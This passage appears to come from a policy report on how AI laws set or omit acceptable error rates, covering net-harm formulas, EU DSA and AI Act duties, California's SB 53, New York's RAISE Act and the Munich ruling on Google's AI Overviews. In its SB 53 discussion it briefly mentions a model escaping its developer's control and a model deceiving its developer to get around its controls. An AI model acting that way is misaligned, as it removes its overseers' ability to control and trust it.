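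Who sets the limit matters as much as how it is set. *RADE* notes that the company operating an AI system has an interest in loose limits and low estimates of harm, because both make more systems look acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates and reports that no major jurisdiction has yet set them. It also notes that for tasks such as emergency response or urgent medical triage, society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate and has no historical accident record from which to derive one, a difficulty that aviation did not face to the same degree.

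### Subtracting the harm AI prevents

A limit on harm alone could ban a system that saves more people than it hurts. For this reason, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the British principle to complex models, includes a model's later benefits in the risk calculation.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI models on medical consultations and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases. A limit of 1% would have ruled out every model, although all of them did better than doing nothing. But doing nothing is a very easy standard to beat, because most patients with a doctor would get some treatment without AI.

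The formula can take account of benefits if the limit applies to net harm:

permitted rate of serious errors = (tolerated net harms + harms prevented) ÷ (uses × share of serious errors that cause harm)

If the system in the earlier example prevented 400 serious injuries or deaths a year, it could cause 500 and still meet a net limit of 100. The permitted error rate would rise from 1 in 100 million uses to 1 in 20 million. Standards that compare AI with people, such as the British requirement that self-driving cars match careful and competent drivers, work similarly but don't require calculating the benefit separately.

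Crediting benefits gives companies a reason to exaggerate them. Prevented harms are also harder to observe than harms caused, because they don't lead to lawsuits. A regulator could credit only benefits that a company has demonstrated in a randomized trial, as Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi tried to do with their AI tool.

Even well-proven benefits may go to people other than those harmed. *RADE* warns that a company can overlook harm to users and third parties if it counts only its own costs, such as refunds and fines. Calculating net harm can also hide their injuries by offsetting them with benefits to others. HSE's upper limit applies regardless of the benefits, so a factory that saves 400 lives elsewhere would still normally have to keep each neighbor's risk of death below 1 in 10,000 a year.

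## What AI laws count: users, incidents, deaths or single false statements

No major AI law sets a maximum error rate like the one aviation regulators apply to aircraft systems. The EU's Digital Services Act counts a service's users. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to declare their systems' accuracy and report serious incidents. Laws in California and New York concern disasters that kill or injure more than 50 people. In a German case about Google's AI Overviews, the judges considered only what the summaries claimed about two companies.

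### A threshold of 45 million users

The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission applied this threshold to ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to come under the law (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land, up from 120 million in October 2025, according to Agence Europe. The company has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

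OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT could spread illegal content or harm elections, public health or children, including how severe and how probable each harm is. It must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The DSA does not require it to publish how often ChatGPT's answers are wrong.

A service can warrant stricter duties as it grows, even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose a safeguard costs €1 million a year to run, whatever the number of users, and prevents one serious injury a year for every 10 million users. A service with 1 million users would pay €10 million for each injury prevented. At ChatGPT, with 159.1 million users, the safeguard would prevent about 16 injuries a year, at roughly €63,000 each. A regulator could reasonably demand it from OpenAI and not from the smaller service's provider.

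Some harms also change in kind as the number of users grows. If a chatbot gives 1 in 1,000 users the wrong date for an election, a service with 100,000 users misleads 100 people. At ChatGPT's size, it would mislead 159,000, which could change the result of a close election.

But a threshold based only on users misses smaller services with much higher error rates. A chatbot with 44 million users and ten times ChatGPT's error rate would make almost three times as many errors as ChatGPT if their users were equally active, yet the extra duties wouldn't apply to it. The threshold also counts a person who asks one question a month the same as someone who talks to the chatbot for hours every day.

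In October 2025, the Commission indicated that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company built them into a service already on the Commission's list, Agence Europe reports. Google Search has been on that list since 2023, so AI Overviews could be covered without reaching 45 million users of their own. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to answer many open questions in the coming months. One is presumably how rules on spreading other people's content apply to text that a company's own model writes.

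The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also considers reach, but gives it a smaller role. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, if the models pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer calculations, based on criteria that include its number of registered users. The law sets no threshold for individual users, but it presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users.

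The number of business users is a poor measure of exposure, because one business user may be a three-person firm and another a bank that uses the model to answer 20 million customers. The number of calculations used in training doesn't measure exposure at all, but the developer knows it before release, when the model has no users to count.

### Accuracy figures without a required level

The AI Act comes closest to requiring an error rate in its rules on high-risk systems, which are used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. These requirements don't generally cover search summaries or general-purpose chatbots.

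The law leaves the choice of metric largely to the provider. When London police used facial recognition at Oxford Circus in 2020, the system correctly ignored 99.9% of innocent people, but only 12.5% of its alerts were correct. A provider could call either figure accuracy. Article 15 also sets no minimum accuracy. A separate article requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but sets no threshold for that either.

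Lawmakers have good reason not to write one percentage into the law, because a 5% error rate may be tolerable in software that suggests training courses to employees but terrible in software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. But without a required level, a company can meet its duty to declare accuracy with a mediocre figure and argue that the figure is appropriate. The declaration also goes to the organization that uses the system, so a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may never see it.

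A 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these rules. It came into force on July 27, according to Cooley (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI inside products, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which explains that one aim was to give companies time to obtain the necessary technical standards. The other main changes Orrick lists concern prohibited uses, data for detecting bias, and enforcement, and none of them sets an acceptable error rate.

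The standards could still supply some of the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can list a European standard in the EU's Official Journal if it finds that the standard accurately reflects the law. Companies that follow a listed standard are presumed to comply. By July 2026, the European committee had published a standard on quality management, but its standards on risk management and on testing computer vision were still drafts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

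Work on a separate accuracy standard had barely begun. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards institute, gives a start date of August 4, 2026, two days after the accuracy duty would originally have taken effect. The draft will contain terminology, requirements and guidance and is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A standard covering both exam software and border checks will more likely explain how to measure accuracy than set a required level.

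### Incidents, deaths and damage

Other provisions apply only after something has gone wrong, or when a company can foresee a disaster.

| Law | Examples of what companies must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | A death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Main high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
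| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, or loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Under the AI Act, one death is enough to make an incident serious. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office, so a death linked to an ordinary chatbot can count too.

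The two American laws cover only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and many of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 requires these large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. New York's legislature originally set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, but later amendments adopted California's figures.

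The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up one user at a time. An attack that injured 51 people would meet the threshold, but the chatbot in the earlier health example never would, even though it harmed about 18,000 people a year, because each person was harmed in a separate conversation.

Lawmakers have reasons to treat disasters separately. An attack that injures thousands of people at once can overwhelm hospitals, and no company could compensate for the worst cases. But SB 53 doesn't set a maximum frequency for disasters, as Britain's limit does for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people. One developer could therefore estimate the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 100,000, and they could disagree about whether the second risk is "material".

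### Incident reports without exposure

A single report can show that a type of failure exists, how it happened and how badly it hurt someone. If the cause is in software that every customer uses, a few reports may justify a repair, as with Waymo's school bus recall. But a regulator can't calculate an error rate from reports alone.

Suppose hospitals use two AI systems to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. The maker of system A reports 12 serious incidents in a year and the maker of system B reports 3. The regulator needs to know how many patients each system assessed before concluding that system A is worse.

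| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 3 |
| Patients assessed | 60 million | 1 million |
| Reported incidents per million patients | 0.2 | 3 |
| Share of incidents that hospitals notice and report | 100% | 33% |
| Actual incidents per million patients | 0.2 | 9 |

System B is 45 times as dangerous per patient, although its maker filed a quarter as many reports. Article 73 of the AI Act, which contains the reporting duty, doesn't require reports to include the number of uses. Under California's law, reports must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but they don't have to include how much the model was used.

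A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. If hospitals reported every incident and system B had none in 1 million patients, the rule of three would put its rate below about 3 per million with 95% confidence. This upper limit cannot be calculated without knowing the number of patients.

The gap in the last two rows of the table would be hardest to close for chatbots. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system has to report a harm when it finds a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone dies at home after a chatbot told them that their symptoms could wait, the company may never find out, whereas a hospital may investigate why a patient died in its waiting room.

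Lawmakers could fix part of this by requiring companies to report their total uses each year, broken down by type. The number of uses matters less for the disasters in the American laws, because no number of harmless answers would make up for one. But the count of disasters may stay at zero for years without showing that the next year will be safe. SB 53 therefore also covers some warning signs. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it outside a test to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

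### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), somebody searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. On January 20, the AI Overview answered yes, followed by claims that the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and changed its name to avoid being identified. Six days later, another summary linked the publisher to unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages.

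Google's system had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. One source it cited, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publisher. The publisher's lawyers complained on February 2, first by email and then, at Google's request, through an online form. A search on February 10 still produced a similar summary. Google asked for more information on February 24, and later versions of the summary warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

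German courts had long protected search engines from liability for the pages they link to, unless someone told them about an obvious violation. Google argued that its summaries deserved the same protection because they only collected information from other websites. The judges disagreed because the AI had written an answer in its own words and structure, and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They held that the statements were Google's own, since Google offered the AI and controlled its algorithms.

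The judges also rejected the idea that readers should have checked the links. A newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, and the AI Overview was just as complete by itself. They added that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, as it argued, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, because the other websites had never made the false claims.

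The order didn't depend on whether Google had been careless or on an error rate, and the judgment's summary of Google's arguments contains no accuracy figure. Afterwards, Google told reporters that it invests heavily so that the "vast majority" of answers are accurate (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

That may well be true, since Oumi found 91% of the summaries in its test correct, but it doesn't help the publisher. The average covers all searches, and the publisher's customers make only a few of them. The judgment gives the dates of three searches for the shop, and all three produced accusations. If 1,000 customers a month saw such a summary, those summaries would add less than 2 in 100 million to Google's overall error rate, even at the lowest estimate of how many summaries Google shows. The publisher could lose many of those customers. The people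 who benefit from the correct summaries are mostly strangers to the publisher and don't pay for its losses.

The false summaries had disappeared by the time of the hearing, and Google argued there was no longer a risk of repetition. The judges replied that the algorithms could produce the same claims again and that Google had not given a binding promise to prevent this. Each violation of the order can cost Google up to €250,000. The judges rejected part of the claim. For example, they refused to ban a statement that the publisher worked with a debt collector, because such work is not disreputable and the publisher had not shown that the statement was false.

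Google said it would appeal, calling the mistakes "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* (2026). The order is a preliminary injunction, and under German procedure such cases can't reach the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court. A national precedent is more likely to come from a case in Hamm, where a court held a company liable under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds that courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg had already accepted similar forms of liability in 2025.

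A Berlin court took a different view on June 1, four days after the Munich decision. It rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results because users understand the results as summaries of other websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The two decisions concern different areas of law, so both could stand.

### The argument that liability would suppress a useful service

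Grünecker, a German law firm, warns that treating every AI answer as the search company's own statement could greatly expand the company's liability and encourage it to restrict those answers too much. The concern is that a company pays for its errors but receives only part of the benefit of its correct answers.

Suppose each summary saves its reader time worth 2 cents and earns the search company half a cent, and one summary in 100,000 defames somebody and does €1,000 of damage. The damage averages 1 cent per summary, so society still gains 1.5 cents from each one. But if the company has to pay for all of the damage, it loses an average of half a cent per summary and would do better to switch the summaries off.

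The Munich judges considered a version of this argument. They replied that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, since ordinary links already make the amount of information online manageable. They also found that Google had claimed, but not shown, that liability would make AI search impossible. This is a fair answer to Google's claim, but a service can still be worth having even if people can manage without it.

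Google would probably keep some summaries. It could drop them only for risky searches, such as a company's name with the word "scam", and still show the links. Some people would then lose an accurate warning. If 90 of 100 such summaries correctly described real complaints and 10 defamed honest businesses, removing all 100 would protect the 10 honest businesses but make it harder to find out about complaints against the other 90.

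The judges required Google to prove claims that seriously damage a reputation, and they didn't accept anonymous customer reviews as evidence. Google had submitted several reviews from customers who complained that they had paid for subscriptions and not received them. A dishonest company could use the same rule to get a summary of genuine complaints removed if Google couldn't prove them.

The calculation above assumes the company must pay damages for every error, but the Munich order only requires Google to stop repeating specific statements. The judges left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained twice. A duty that begins with a complaint would cost far less. If one defamed person in ten complained and each check cost Google €100, the cost would be 0.01 cents per summary instead of 1 cent.

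A low error rate could still matter in a later claim for damages, which in German law normally requires intent or negligence. Google could cite it as evidence that its general precautions were reasonable. It would be much weaker evidence that Google acted reasonably in the eight days between the publisher's first complaint and the search that produced a similar summary, because by then Google knew which answer to check.
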